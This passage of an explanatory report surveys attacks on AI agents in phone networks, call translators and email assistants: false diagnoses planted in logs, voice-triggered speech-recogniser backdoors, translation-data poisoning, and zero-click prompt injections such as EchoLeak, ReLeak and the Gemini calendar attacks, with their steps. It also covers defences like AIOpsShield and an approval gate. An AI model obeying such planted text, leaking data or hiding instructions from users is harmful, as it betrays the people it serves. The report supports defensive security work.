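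The attack succeeded 90% of the time on average. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, which more often detected that the planted text did not belong in a log. The hotel service was the hardest target, at 82%, because an outsider could affect only records of web addresses, and their formatting garbled the text.

The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections, three times each, in the setup where their own attack was easiest. None succeeded, and in over half of the trials the agent recognised the text as malicious. Their own attack also got past three detectors built to catch prompt injection, including one from Microsoft and one from Meta. Protection against injected orders evidently doesn't extend to plausible technical explanations.

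"Success" here means that the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted, as judged by another OpenAI model. The researchers checked 20 of that model's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. Where a person approves each repair, the attacker must still deceive that person, but the agents made this easier by often adding true details to the false diagnosis. For example, they looked up and included the exact version of the web server, which an outsider could not easily have known.

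### Removing the outsider's words

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from the telemetry before the agent reads it. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends a unique marker word through every public input it can find, then searches the logs for the marker to identify where outsiders can write. It creates a template for each log entry containing the marker, using a language model for the less regular ones, and the researchers recommend checking these by hand.

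Once the agent is running, the tool replaces the outsider's text in each matching entry with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still work out that one user caused a hundred errors. Engineers can still see the original log.

When the team repeated the attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. The agents still diagnosed faults almost as well as before, because a user's exact words rarely help explain why a server has failed. The defence depends on finding every place where outside text can enter. It also does not protect against an intruder who already controls a machine inside the network and can write whole log entries.

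The data that AT&T's software analyses includes trouble tickets, and a carrier may need the customer's own words ("calls drop whenever I go upstairs") to diagnose a fault. Replacing those words with a label would make the ticket useless. The defence therefore suits error logs better than tickets, although tickets are easier for an outsider to write.

Nobody ran these tests on a telephone network. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4.1's greater resistance suggests that current models would resist better, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

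### A gate between the agent and the network

A carrier can also accept that its agent will sometimes believe false text, and prevent the agent from acting on it. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on network operations. In each of its 130 scenarios, an AI agent receives a task from an operator together with a ticket, alert, log extract, chat message or similar text. The agent then picks one action, such as fetching logs, opening an incident ticket or changing a device's configuration.

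Forty scenarios are harmless. Another 40 contain crude attacks that tell the agent to ignore policy, and 40 contain more believable ones, such as a claim that a manager has approved a configuration change or that a supplier urgently demands it. In the last ten, the change has really been approved and the agent should make it. Each scenario was run on three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), so the 80 attack scenarios gave 240 attack instances.

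| Protection | Unsafe actions in attack scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 82.50% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.63% |
| Repeated safety reminders | 21.67% |
| Marking the untrusted text | 18.33% |
| A second model call that judges the action without seeing the untrusted text | 10.00% |
| Blocking all configuration changes | 5.00% |
| Gate that checks the approval record | 0% |

The figure for safety instructions does not equal a whole number of cases out of 240, so it may come from a smaller set. Between a tenth and a quarter of the attacks still worked against defences that rely on a model's judgement. Blocking every configuration change stopped more attacks, but it also stopped all the approved changes, which would make the agent useless for much of its work.

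The gate is ordinary software that treats the agent's output as a proposal. It looks up each proposed configuration change in a separate approval system and checks that the change has approval and a request number, that the maintenance window is open, and that the device, the tool and the exact configuration match the record. If any check fails, the gate blocks the change. It ignores the ticket, even if someone has written there that the manager agreed. This restores the separation between commands and data that language models lack.

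The gate allowed none of the 240 unsafe actions and let all the approved changes through. For zero failures in $n$ trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that the researchers used is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{240+1.96^2} \approx 1.58\%$$

This number deserves less weight than the gate's design. The gate follows fixed rules, so barring a bug, it would block an unapproved configuration change every time. The formula also treats the trials as independent, but each of the 80 scenarios appears three times.

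The gate works only if the approval record can be trusted, an assumption that Shayoni and colleagues state. Anyone who can write to the approval system can approve an attack. A dishonest administrator might have that access, and so might an intruder who had got as far into a carrier as the agent in Operation Snowball. Pasquini and colleagues' results suggest that deceiving an engineer would be easier. If an agent presents an engineer with a false diagnosis full of correct details, the engineer may enter a genuine approval for a harmful change. The gate would then find a matching record and let the change through.

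The experiment has other limits. It tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models are thought to have, so the undefended rate of 82.5% may not apply to those. The gate should work about equally well with any model, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Each test ended after one action, but in real work an agent might fetch a log as a harmless first step, find hidden instructions in it, and act on them later. The researchers leave that case to future work.

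Requiring human approval for every change could be too slow. T-Mobile's network could not have restored most of its coverage within an hour if a person had needed to approve each antenna adjustment. A carrier would probably have to approve some kinds of change in advance, within set limits, and an attacker could then make any change those limits allow.

### Outage, diversion, copying and delay

An *outage* caused by a manipulated or faulty network AI is *argued only*, although laboratory work comes close to demonstrating one. In NetInjectBench, models chose unapproved configuration changes because of text an attacker could have written, but nobody measured what such a change would do to a working network. The Facebook outage shows that a change to shared equipment can have an enormous effect, though an agent limited to a few radio sites could do much less. Large outages are at least obvious,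 so the carrier will look for the cause at once.

Diversion by people is *observed in the wild* in the SilentAir case, with stronger evidence for texts than for voice calls. Diversion by a compromised AI is *argued only*, and it would require control over subscriber entries or routes that no carrier is known to have given an agent. An agent with that control might be harder to catch than SilentAir was. Enea found the group by studying the links between operators but, The Hacker News notes, could not see traffic inside the hijacked networks. An agent in Bob's home network could change his entry directly, without sending a suspicious message across any border. The new destination would still be on record, so an independent system could look for subscribers whose phones are active in one place while the database sends their texts to another. Diverted messages with end-to-end encryption would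 stay unreadable.

*Copying* leaves even less to find, since every call and text still arrives. Salt Typhoon shows that people have done it on a large scale, so copying without AI is *observed in the wild*. Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, describes malware called SIGweaver that monitors all the signalling traffic passing through an infected server. A group called Weaver Ant kept its access to a major Asian telecom company for more than four years, and Capacity reports that investigators found it while looking into another threat. Copying by a compromised network AI is *argued only*. It would need less authority than diversion, because many network agents already read metadata for their normal work. An approval gate would not help much against an agent that misused data it had permission to read. The carrier would have to restrict where the agent can send data, and give it totals instead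 of individual records wherever totals are enough.

*Selective delay* means slowing or holding back the traffic of chosen people while everyone else's flows normally. Governments have slowed whole services, as Russia did with Twitter in 2021. A network AI doing this to selected people is *argued only*, and neither of the two experiments tested it. The method would suit such an agent because deciding whose traffic gets priority on a crowded network may be part of its job. It could make a login code useless by holding it until it expires. On a voice call, an extra half-second in each direction is enough to make people talk over each other, and most callers would blame a bad line.

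Average figures would not reveal it either. Suppose a carrier delivers 100 million texts a day and an agent delays 100 of them by ten seconds each. The average delivery time rises by

$$\frac{100 \times 10\ \text{s}}{100{,}000{,}000} = 0.00001\ \text{s}$$

or ten microseconds. To find the delay, the carrier would have to compare individual subscribers under similar conditions, using measurements from equipment the agent does not control. Test phones would help only if the agent could not tell them from real customers and had some reason to delay their messages.

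## Could an AI translator change what two people say to each other?

An AI translator replaces every word spoken on a call, so a compromised one could leave two people with different ideas of what they had agreed. A network agent can delay or divert a call, but it doesn't change the caller's words. Researchers have built most of the parts needed for a translator attack in laboratories, but there is no publicly known case of one on a real call.

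### From speech to speech

Suppose Alice, who speaks only English, phones a hotel in Tokyo whose receptionist speaks only Japanese. A typical translator handles each sentence in three steps:

1. *Speech recognition* turns the sound of Alice's voice into English text.
2. *Translation* turns the English text into Japanese text.
3. *Speech synthesis* turns the Japanese text into sound, often in an imitation of Alice's voice.

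Each step works only from the output of the one before. If the recogniser drops the word "not", the translation model may translate the altered sentence perfectly, and the synthesiser then reads it out with no sign of the error. An attacker therefore needs to control only one of the three steps. Some newer systems use a single model that converts speech directly into translated speech, which leaves no transcript to inspect.

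Translation also causes a delay that faster computers cannot eliminate. Japanese, for example, marks negation at the end of the verb, which usually ends the sentence (*taberu* means "eat" and *tabenai* means "not eat"). A translator that began speaking English too early would have to guess whether the sentence was negative. According to T-Mobile's support page *Live Translation*, the service waits for a complete thought before it translates. Meanwhile, the listener briefly hears the speaker's original voice, which fades once the translation starts, and the speaker hears a soft tone.

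### Where the carriers run it

T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, told Fierce Network that the company had placed an AI agent in its IMS, the part of the core network that handles voice calls over 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi (*T-Mobile is trying to make voice calling cool again*). Saw (2026) writes in *T‑Mobile Live Translation and the Rise of Intelligent Connectivity* that the models run on computers near the edge of the network and in a distributed cloud. A customer turns translation on by dialling a short code during a call, and the other person can be on any network.

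T-Mobile has not named the companies that supply the models. *T-Mobile US readies AI live translation trial* reports that the carrier started with two large language models and later added a third. Saw told Fierce Network that T-Mobile can plug in whichever model is best at the time. This makes the service harder to defend, because a security test of one model does not cover its replacement, and each supplier is another company where an insider or an intruder could tamper with the product.

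The trial opened to selected customers on May 21, 2026, with more than 80 languages, up from about 50 announced in February. T-Mobile planned a commercial launch before the end of the year. On its product page, T-Mobile describes the service as in beta and "coming soon for all".

According to Business of Tech (2026), a newsletter for IT providers, T-Mobile says it will not store call recordings or transcripts, but outsiders cannot independently check this. BGR's *T-Mobile Just Released Its Network-Based Live Translation Beta* found no mention of user privacy on the product page.

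Deutsche Telekom's Magenta AI Call Assistant likewise runs in the network and needs no app. It uses voice models from ElevenLabs, and Radisys connected it to the network. *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network* (Fulde, 2026) announced plans to offer it to customers in Germany during 2026, starting with translation, call summaries and answers to questions. The announcement does not confirm that the service has launched.

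Customers must opt in, and the assistant notifies everyone on the call when it is active. Deutsche Telekom promises not to store or analyse any conversation before the customer activates the assistant by saying "Hey Magenta". Since there is no app on the phone, some software in the network presumably has to monitor the audio for that phrase, even if it discards everything else. The promise does not cover speech after activation, and to produce a call summary, the system must keep the content at least until the summary is written.

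Other European carriers are testing the same idea. Daws (2026) reports in *Vodafone tests live network AI translation with Ericsson* that the two companies have completed a trial in five languages on a live network.

### Neither speaker can compare the two versions

People who share a language catch many errors on a bad line because they notice a wrong word. Alice and the receptionist cannot, because neither understands the other's original sentence and a language model produces a false translation as fluently as a correct one. They can judge only whether the conversation makes sense, and it usually still makes sense when a date or price is wrong.

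Alice can't rely on asking the receptionist to read the booking back, because the read-back passes through the same translator. If the translator changed Friday to Saturday on the way out, it could change Saturday to Friday on the way back, and neither of them would notice. The attacker's software would have to keep track of its own changes, which is harder than replacing one word, but a language model with the whole conversation in its input could easily do it. A second translator from an unrelated company would offer a real check.

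T-Mobile promises on its support page that the other person hears every word, with "no censorship or editing". The small print of its February press release warns that the translations are AI-generated and that the company does not guarantee their accuracy. A customer cannot test the promise during a call, and the warning gives the company an innocent explanation for almost any change.

### A bank account number replaced mid-call

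In 2024 IBM demonstrated that software could alter one detail of a live conversation while leaving the rest alone. Both speakers used the same language, so the software did not translate anything. Lee, in *Audio-jacking*, describes how it worked:

1. The program sat between the two speakers and converted each sentence to text.
2. A language model decided whether the speaker was giving out bank account details.
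3. If not, the program played the original sound.
4. If so, the model put a different account into the sentence, and a synthesiser read the new sentence in a clone of the speaker's voice.

So almost everything the listener heard was genuine. Earlier attackers would have struggled with the second step, because people rarely say "bank account" every time they mean one, but the language model could work out that "it" in "Could you repeat it?" referred to the account. Lee writes that three seconds of speech were enough to clone someone's voice.

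The program needed a few extra seconds to alter a sentence, partly because its language model and speech service ran on remote computers. It filled the delay with a phrase about needing a moment to look up the number. The cloned voice also had to match the speaker's tone and pace, and Lee expected longer, more complicated conversations to be harder to manipulate. He gives no success rate and reports no test on people unaware of the experiment. This attack's grade is *shown in the laboratory*.

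IBM's attacker also had to get onto the call, for example by putting malicious software on a phone or taking over an internet calling service. A carrier's translator is already on the call, and T-Mobile's already imitates the caller's voice. The filler phrase would be unnecessary because users expect a pause. Someone who took control of such a translator would only have to add a rule for what to change.

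Lee advises people to paraphrase and repeat important details. On a call in one language, this forces the attacker's software to recognise a detail such as an account number in a new form and to alter speech in both directions. This helps much less on a translated call, because the software already replaces both sides of the conversation.

### Faster voices since 2024

IBM cloned the voices before the call. T-Mobile says its network learns a caller's voice during the call, quickly enough for natural conversation. Mike Katz, its business and product chief, contrasted the service with older ones that lag and speak in a robotic voice. These are marketing claims rather than measurements, and the service still has to wait for a speaker to complete a thought.

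Independent researchers have also carried out a related attack without access to the carrier. In *Injected and Leaked*, Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) used radio signals to overhear the sound inside an internet-connected desk phone and then insert false speech into it. Their equipment was in a suitcase in a hallway, 50 centimetres from the phone and behind an office wall. It picked up a boss's voice from the phone, cloned it, waited for words such as "quote" and generated a suitable false reply, which came out of the employee's headset.

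On a standard measure of intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1, the injected speech differed from the boss's real speech by an average of 0.071. That is close, but the score does not measure whether an employee would believe the reply. The equipment switched between listening and inserting speech, so it could add sentences to a conversation but did not rewrite the boss's own. Yan and colleagues showed in the laboratory that a system can overhear a conversation, clone a voice and reply, all during a call. An attack through a compromised translator would be easier, because the sound arrives in digital form and the speaker waits for the output.

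### A backdoor set off by one person's voice

An attacker who wants to harm one politician needs a translator that works properly for everyone else. The backdoors described earlier depend on a trigger phrase or file path in the input. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a person's natural voice as the trigger. The backdoor can then activate whatever the target says, and the attacker does not have to tamper with the call.

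Their attacker has access to the model during fine-tuning, perhaps as a dishonest employee of the supplier, and has some public recordings of the target. The attack has two phases. Speech recognisers normally learn to ignore who is speaking, so the first phase reverses this. The researchers trained each model on 28,539 recordings of 251 people reading aloud. For the transcription models, they rewarded it both for correct text and for identifying the speaker:

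$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the total error that training reduces, and the factor 0.3 sets the weight given to identifying the speaker. In the second phase, the model trained on a mix of the target's speech with false transcripts and other people's speech with correct ones.

The main target was the actress Judi Dench. The poisoned data consisted of two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning program. The clean data consisted of about 3,900 recordings of other speakers. Using four or six minutes of real speech barely improved the attack, so one short interview would supply enough material.

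The team then tested the models on real recordings of Dench from sessions not used in the training. In the suppression attack, the model replaced whatever she said with a fixed phrase. In the second attack, it kept her words and added an instruction to transfer $5,000. In the third, it reversed her meaning by adding or removing a "not". Whisper is a transcription model from OpenAI, and Parakeet is one from NVIDIA. The two Qwen models are language models that accept sound directly.

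| Attack | Model | Worked on the target's speech | Set off by other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% |
| Suppression | Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Suppression | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% |
| Suppression | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% |
| Added instruction | Whisper-medium | 93.2% | 1.7% |
| Added instruction | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.3% |
| Reversed meaning | Whisper-medium | 35.0% | 1.6% |

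Dench was an easier target than four other actors, for whom suppression on Whisper-medium worked between 49.9% and 67.7% of the time. Voices similar to the target's sometimes triggered the backdoor by mistake. The 16 speakers whose voices were closest to Naomi Watts's triggered hers in 10.9% of recordings. The Qwen models were even less selective. On one collection of ordinary speech, the smaller one produced the attacker's phrase for 26% of recordings, which a supplier would almost certainly notice.

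Adding an instruction does harm only if another system acts on it. Krčo and colleagues passed the altered transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank. When Whisper-medium had inserted the instruction, the agents made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the agent. For the most compliant agent, the overall chance that a recording of Dench would end in a transfer was therefore about

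$$0.932 \times 0.823 \approx 77\%$$

A translator that only translates has no access to anyone's bank account. But Deutsche Telekom wants its assistant to make bookings and fill in forms during calls. If it does, an inserted sentence could trigger an action that neither speaker asked for.

Reversing meaning is the attack that matters most for translation, and it worked least well. A fixed phrase is the same every time, but to reverse a sentence the model has to find the right verb and change it grammatically. The first training phase made a large difference, as the success rate without it was only 12.6%. The attack also made the model worse at ordinary work, raising the share of wrong words on one benchmark from 6.7% to 19.7%. A carrier that compared the new model with the old one before putting it into service would notice this, but would probably reject the model as a poor product without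 suspecting an attack.

Phone lines can weaken the trigger. Limiting the audio to the narrow frequency range of a traditional telephone line reduced suppression on Whisper-medium from 90.2% to an average of 53.2% across three training runs. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so the attack must have worked almost every time in one run and almost never in another. Calls between modern mobile phones usually carry a wider range of frequencies and should preserve more of what makes a voice recognisable.

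Two defences had mixed results. The first, training the finished model a little more on clean speech, nearly removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium. The attack's success rate there fell from 55.4% for Dev Patel and 66.4% for Watts to at most 2.3%. The defence was much less reliable on the smaller Qwen model, where extra training on recordings from the European Parliament lowered the rate for Watts only from 50.9% to 45.7%. Training on clean recordings of the target's own voice lowered it to zero, but a carrier does not know whom an attacker has chosen.

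The other defence disguised the speaker's voice before the model processed it. The attack's success rate dropped to 13% or less, but rose to between 52.6% and 99.1% when the researchers included disguised recordings of the target in the poisoned data.

This backdoor is graded *shown in the laboratory* for transcription, mostly in English. Krčo and colleagues did not test translation or real phone calls. Many translators use the same type of speech recogniser as their first step, so the attack could plausibly work on them too, but for translated calls it remains *argued only*.

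### False translations planted in text

The translation step can also go wrong even when the recogniser works. Most translation models of the last decade learned from *parallel data*, pairs of sentences in two languages that mean the same thing. Developers collect many of these pairs automatically from websites that publish in both languages. An attacker can publish such a page with a deliberately false pair, for example a German sentence that mentions a politician and an English version that calls her a criminal. The pair looks normal to the collecting software because most of its words match.

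A model trained on enough of these pairs learns to add the insult whenever the name comes up. A rare name makes the easiest target. If $p$ poisoned pairs and $c$ clean ones contain the name, the poisoned share of what the model learns about it is

$$\frac{p}{p+c}$$

If a term appears in 20 clean sentence pairs and 80 poisoned ones, 80% of the pairs containing it are poisoned, however many millions of other sentences the training data contains. The same 80 pairs would hardly affect the translation of "London", which appears in many more clean pairs.

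In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2021), Xu and colleagues reported success rates above 50% against translation systems trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, with as little as 0.006% of the data poisoned. That would be 600 pairs in a collection of ten million.

*Putting Words into the System's Mouth*, a companion paper by Wang and colleagues from the same year, showed that an attacker can supply text in the target language alone. Developers often enlarge their training data by machine-translating ordinary target-language text back into the source language. The attacker can plant sentences that attach an insult to a name, written so that the back-translation tends to omit the insult. The developer's own software then creates the false pair. The attack required poisoning about 0.02% of the training set.

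These experiments are graded *shown in the laboratory*, and they tested an older generation of translators. Large language models learn to translate from a much wider mixture of text, so the percentages do not apply to them. However, Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a larger training set does not by itself protect a model.

Translators built on language models are also open to prompt injection, unlike older ones. In 2024, Sun and Miceli-Barone asked several families of models to translate questions that began with an order to answer the question instead. Some models obeyed the order, and under certain conditions the larger ones were more likely to do so, perhaps because they were better at following instructions in general. The models tested are now old. An answer in place of a translation is easy to spot, but if a planted instruction made the model mistranslate one clause, the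 change would be harder to notice.

This route is less useful to an attacker on a phone call than in a document. Usually only the two speakers supply the words, and a caller who wants to deceive the other person can simply lie. Translated mail and web pages are better targets because a third party may have written part of the text.

### An arrest over a greeting

In October 2017 the newspaper Haaretz reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. The post was a photograph of him beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook automatically translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". Police suspected that he planned to use the bulldozer in an attack, and no Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the arrest. The police released him after several hours of questioning.

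Nobody had tampered with the translator, but the case shows how much damage one wrong phrase can do when the reader is already suspicious and trusts the software. An attacker might prefer mistranslation to a cruder method because the victim would probably take it for an error. The worker could at least point to his original caption, which any Arabic speaker could read, whereas a translated phone call normally leaves no record of the original words.

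### One missing "not"

Suppose a nurse who speaks only English phones Carmen, who speaks only Spanish, the evening before Carmen's operation. The nurse wants her to skip a dose of a medicine that worsens bleeding. An attacker has compromised the speech recogniser so that it removes negations from the nurse's speech.

| Stage | Working properly | Compromised |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's words | "Do not take your blood thinner tonight." | "Do not take your blood thinner tonight." |
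| Recognised text | "Do not take your blood thinner tonight." | "Do take your blood thinner tonight." |
| Spanish translation | "No se tome el anticoagulante esta noche." | "Tómese el anticoagulante esta noche." |
| What Carmen understands | Skip tonight's dose | Take tonight's dose |

The nurse hears the soft tone that means the system is working. Carmen hears a moment of English, then the nurse's voice telling her in clear Spanish to take the medicine. The advice is ordinary, and nothing about it sounds wrong.

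The next few seconds decide whether the change survives. If Carmen answers "Sí, entendido" ("Yes, understood"), the nurse hears a correct translation and moves on. If Carmen answers that she will take it tonight, a correct translation of her reply exposes the problem at once. A backdoor tied to the nurse's voice would not touch that reply. To hide the first change, the attacker has to reverse Carmen's sentence as well. If each reversal succeeded 35% of the time, as in Krčo and colleagues' experiment, and the two were independent, both would succeed only about 12% of the time:

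$$0.35 \times 0.35 \approx 0.12$$

A nurse who asks "What will you do with the tablets tonight?" therefore has a good chance of catching this attack, much better than a nurse who asks "Do you understand?"

The question helps less if the attacker controls a language model with the whole conversation in its input. An insider at the carrier or its supplier could add an instruction to the translator's prompt, much as someone did with Grok, and the model could then keep both sides of the conversation consistent. This version of the attack is *argued only*. It needs no poisoned training data and would not cause more translation mistakes than usual on other calls.

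Carmen might also notice the change from the original voice, which T-Mobile plays briefly before fading it out. The sentence starts with "Do not", and many people who speak no English would recognise the word "not". She wouldn't hear the negation if it came later, as in "Take the white tablets but not the blood thinner".

After the call, an investigator would need the original audio. The recogniser's transcript would be useless by itself, because it already contains the false sentence and matches the Spanish. If Carmen or the nurse had recorded the call on her own phone, a bilingual listener could find the missing word in a minute. The carrier could not help if it keeps its promise to store neither recordings nor transcripts. Storing neither protects callers from eavesdropping and data theft, but it also removes the best evidence that anyone changed their words. The hospital would know only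 that Carmen had taken the medicine, and would most likely conclude that she had misunderstood.

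## What can happen when an AI sorts and summarises the inbox?

Unlike a call translator, an inbox assistant leaves the original messages in place, but a busy user may read only its summaries. A compromised assistant can misreport a message, hide it, or send private mail to a stranger. Researchers have made assistants from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI leak data, often with a single email or calendar invitation. There are no publicly known victims of these attacks.

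### From mailbox to answer

Suppose Bob asks his assistant when his hospital appointment is. His mailbox holds 40,000 messages, too many to give a model at once, so the assistant works in three steps:

1. *Retrieval*: software selects the few messages that seem most relevant to the question.
2. *Context*: it places them in the model's *context*, the text that the model receives before it answers, next to the operator's instructions and Bob's question.
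3. *Output*: the model writes an answer or a summary, assigns a priority, or calls a *tool*, a function that sends mail, adds a calendar entry or does something else on Bob's behalf.

Many systems carry out the first step by turning the question and each message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If $q$ is the list for the question and $m$ the list for a message, a common measure of how well they match is

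$$\text{similarity}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\|q\|\,\|m\|}$$

which is close to 1 when the two are about the same thing. The software takes the messages with the highest scores.

A planted message has no effect until the software retrieves it, so an attacker has to guess what the user will ask. That is easy if Bob often asks for a summary of his latest mail, because the software will retrieve a message that arrived this morning whatever it is about. Once the message is in the model's context, the model may follow instructions in it, for the reasons given earlier.

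### False summaries

AI summaries can be wrong even when nobody has attacked the system. In December 2024 some BBC readers received an AI-written iPhone alert with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert appeared to come from the BBC's own app. The BBC complained that month, but Apple did not respond until January 2025, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple first promised to make the AI's role clearer, then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

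Apple brought back notification summaries for news apps in iOS 26. In a test version, users could choose whether to turn them on and saw a red warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. The same feature summarises texts and emails. The non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 10,000 of its summaries and found systematic bias, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

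The BBC could catch the error because its headline was public and it had staff to pursue a complaint. If the assistant misreports a text from Alice, only Bob can compare the summary with the original, and he probably won't, because he asked for the summary to avoid reading the text.

An outsider can also insert false content into a summary. In July 2025 Marco Figueroa, a researcher at Mozilla's bug-bounty programme 0din, showed that invisible text in an email could make Gmail's Gemini summary display a fake security warning with a phone number to call. TechSpot's *Google Gemini vulnerable to a stupidly easy prompt injection attack* reports that 0din rated the risk as moderate, since the victim still had to act on the warning, and that Google said it was adding several layers of defence. People who would distrust such a warning from a stranger may believe it in a summary written by Google's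 software. This attack's grade is *shown on a deployed product*.

### Messages the user never sees

An attacker can sometimes hide a genuine message without giving the AI any instructions. If the software puts only ten messages into the AI's context, the attacker can send ten emails that very closely match a question the user is likely to ask, and these can push out the genuine one.

Planted instructions can also suppress information even when the model does not fully obey them. In a laboratory test in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a user asked an assistant how many deal discrepancies occurred daily and which types were most common. The assistant retrieved a planted email that contained an instruction to ignore discrepancies and just answer "Yes". It reported this instruction to the user, as a developer would want, but still gave no figures.

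Nobody has publicly shown an assistant ranking one sender's mail low for months, so this attack is *argued only*. The nearest demonstration on a real product is the deletion of calendar entries, one of the attacks on Gemini described below. Suppressing a sender's mail would be easier for an insider who could edit the system prompt than for an outsider. Bob could find the missing messages by searching his mailbox without the assistant, if he had a reason to look.

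### EchoLeak

The evidence is strongest for data theft. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found an attack (EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711) on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's office programs. Fortune (2025) called it the first known *zero-click* attack on an AI agent. The victim did not have to open the attacker's email or click on anything, but did have to use Copilot in the normal way.

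Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's account:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message resembles an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's detector for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. The software retrieves the attacker's email along with confidential material.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts an image in its answer, with the confidential text written into the image's web address. Microsoft's filter removes ordinary outside links but misses this less common format.
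4. The employee's app loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the secret in it, to the attacker.

The app was supposed to load images only from approved sites. Aim got around this by sending the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft finished repairing the fault on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the attack on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Unlike this attack, an earlier one on the same assistant required a click. It hid inbox data in a link that the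 victim had to follow, and Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

### An invitation that opens the windows

Google's assistant, Gemini, had a similar weakness, with effects outside the inbox. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) explain in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that Gemini's main model plans a series of tasks and hands them to specialised agents for Gmail, Calendar, Google Home and other services. Text in a calendar invitation could therefore influence what the Google Home agent did.

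The attacker needed only the victim's email address to send an email or invitation with an instruction in its subject line. The attack began when the victim asked Gemini about mail or upcoming events. The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios on their own accounts, across Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. In some, Gemini deleted appointments or leaked mail. In others, it opened the windows of a flat, turned on the boiler, or started a Zoom call that filmed the user.

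Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using a scale adapted from car security. They informed Google on February 22, 2025. Before the paper came out that August, Google added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. The researchers judged that countermeasures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques theoretical in a statement, although the team had recorded all 14 on video.

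A later attack used the calendar to get data out. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how researchers at Miggo Security planted an instruction in an invitation's description. When the user asked about the day's meetings, Gemini gave a harmless reply but also created a new event summarising the user's private meetings. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could read that event. No email left the account, and there was no suspicious link for a filter to catch. Google has since fixed the flaw.

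### Copilot leaks again

The most serious comparable case of 2026 is ReLeak, which the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published on December 3. They used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts against Microsoft 365 Copilot, and found three ways to steal data with an email that the victim never had to open. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed it when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. Pasquini and colleagues' false diagnoses misled network agents in much the same way.

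After EchoLeak, Microsoft restricted the images that a user's browser could load. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that ReLeak used Microsoft's own services instead of the browser. In the first version, the search engine Bing fetched the image. In the second, Copilot created a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background software then visited. The third version sent data from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, which was not supposed to have open access to the internet. Cato knew of no affected customers, although TechRadar's headline used the word "campaign".

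The main attacks that needed no click on a malicious link are these:

| Attack | Product | Finder | What the user did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Security | Asked Copilot a question | May 2025 |
| Gemini invitations | Gemini apps, Google Assistant | Nassi, Cohen and Yair | Asked about mail, events or files | Before August 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Radware | Ran research on a connected inbox | August 2025 |
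| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | Radware | Had ChatGPT process mail | December 2025 |
| Calendar leak | Gemini | Miggo Security | Asked about the day's meetings | By January 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs | Asked Copilot to deal with mail | September to November 2026 |

All six are graded *shown on a deployed product*. A seventh, SearchLeak, needed one click but could steal login codes as well as mail from Copilot's business version, according to Varonis, which found it (*SearchLeak*, 2026).

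The absence of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because some of these thefts would leave little evidence for a victim to find. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and company might have had no record of it leaving.

### A message that copies itself

An email that can make an assistant write to other people may also be able to spread. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built such a message, described in *Here Comes the AI Worm*. They called it Morris-II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. It works as follows:

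1. The attacker emails Alice. The message tells any AI that processes it to do something harmful, such as collecting personal details, and to copy the whole instruction into its output.
2. Alice's assistant retrieves this message while drafting a reply to Bob. It adds the details and the instruction to the reply.
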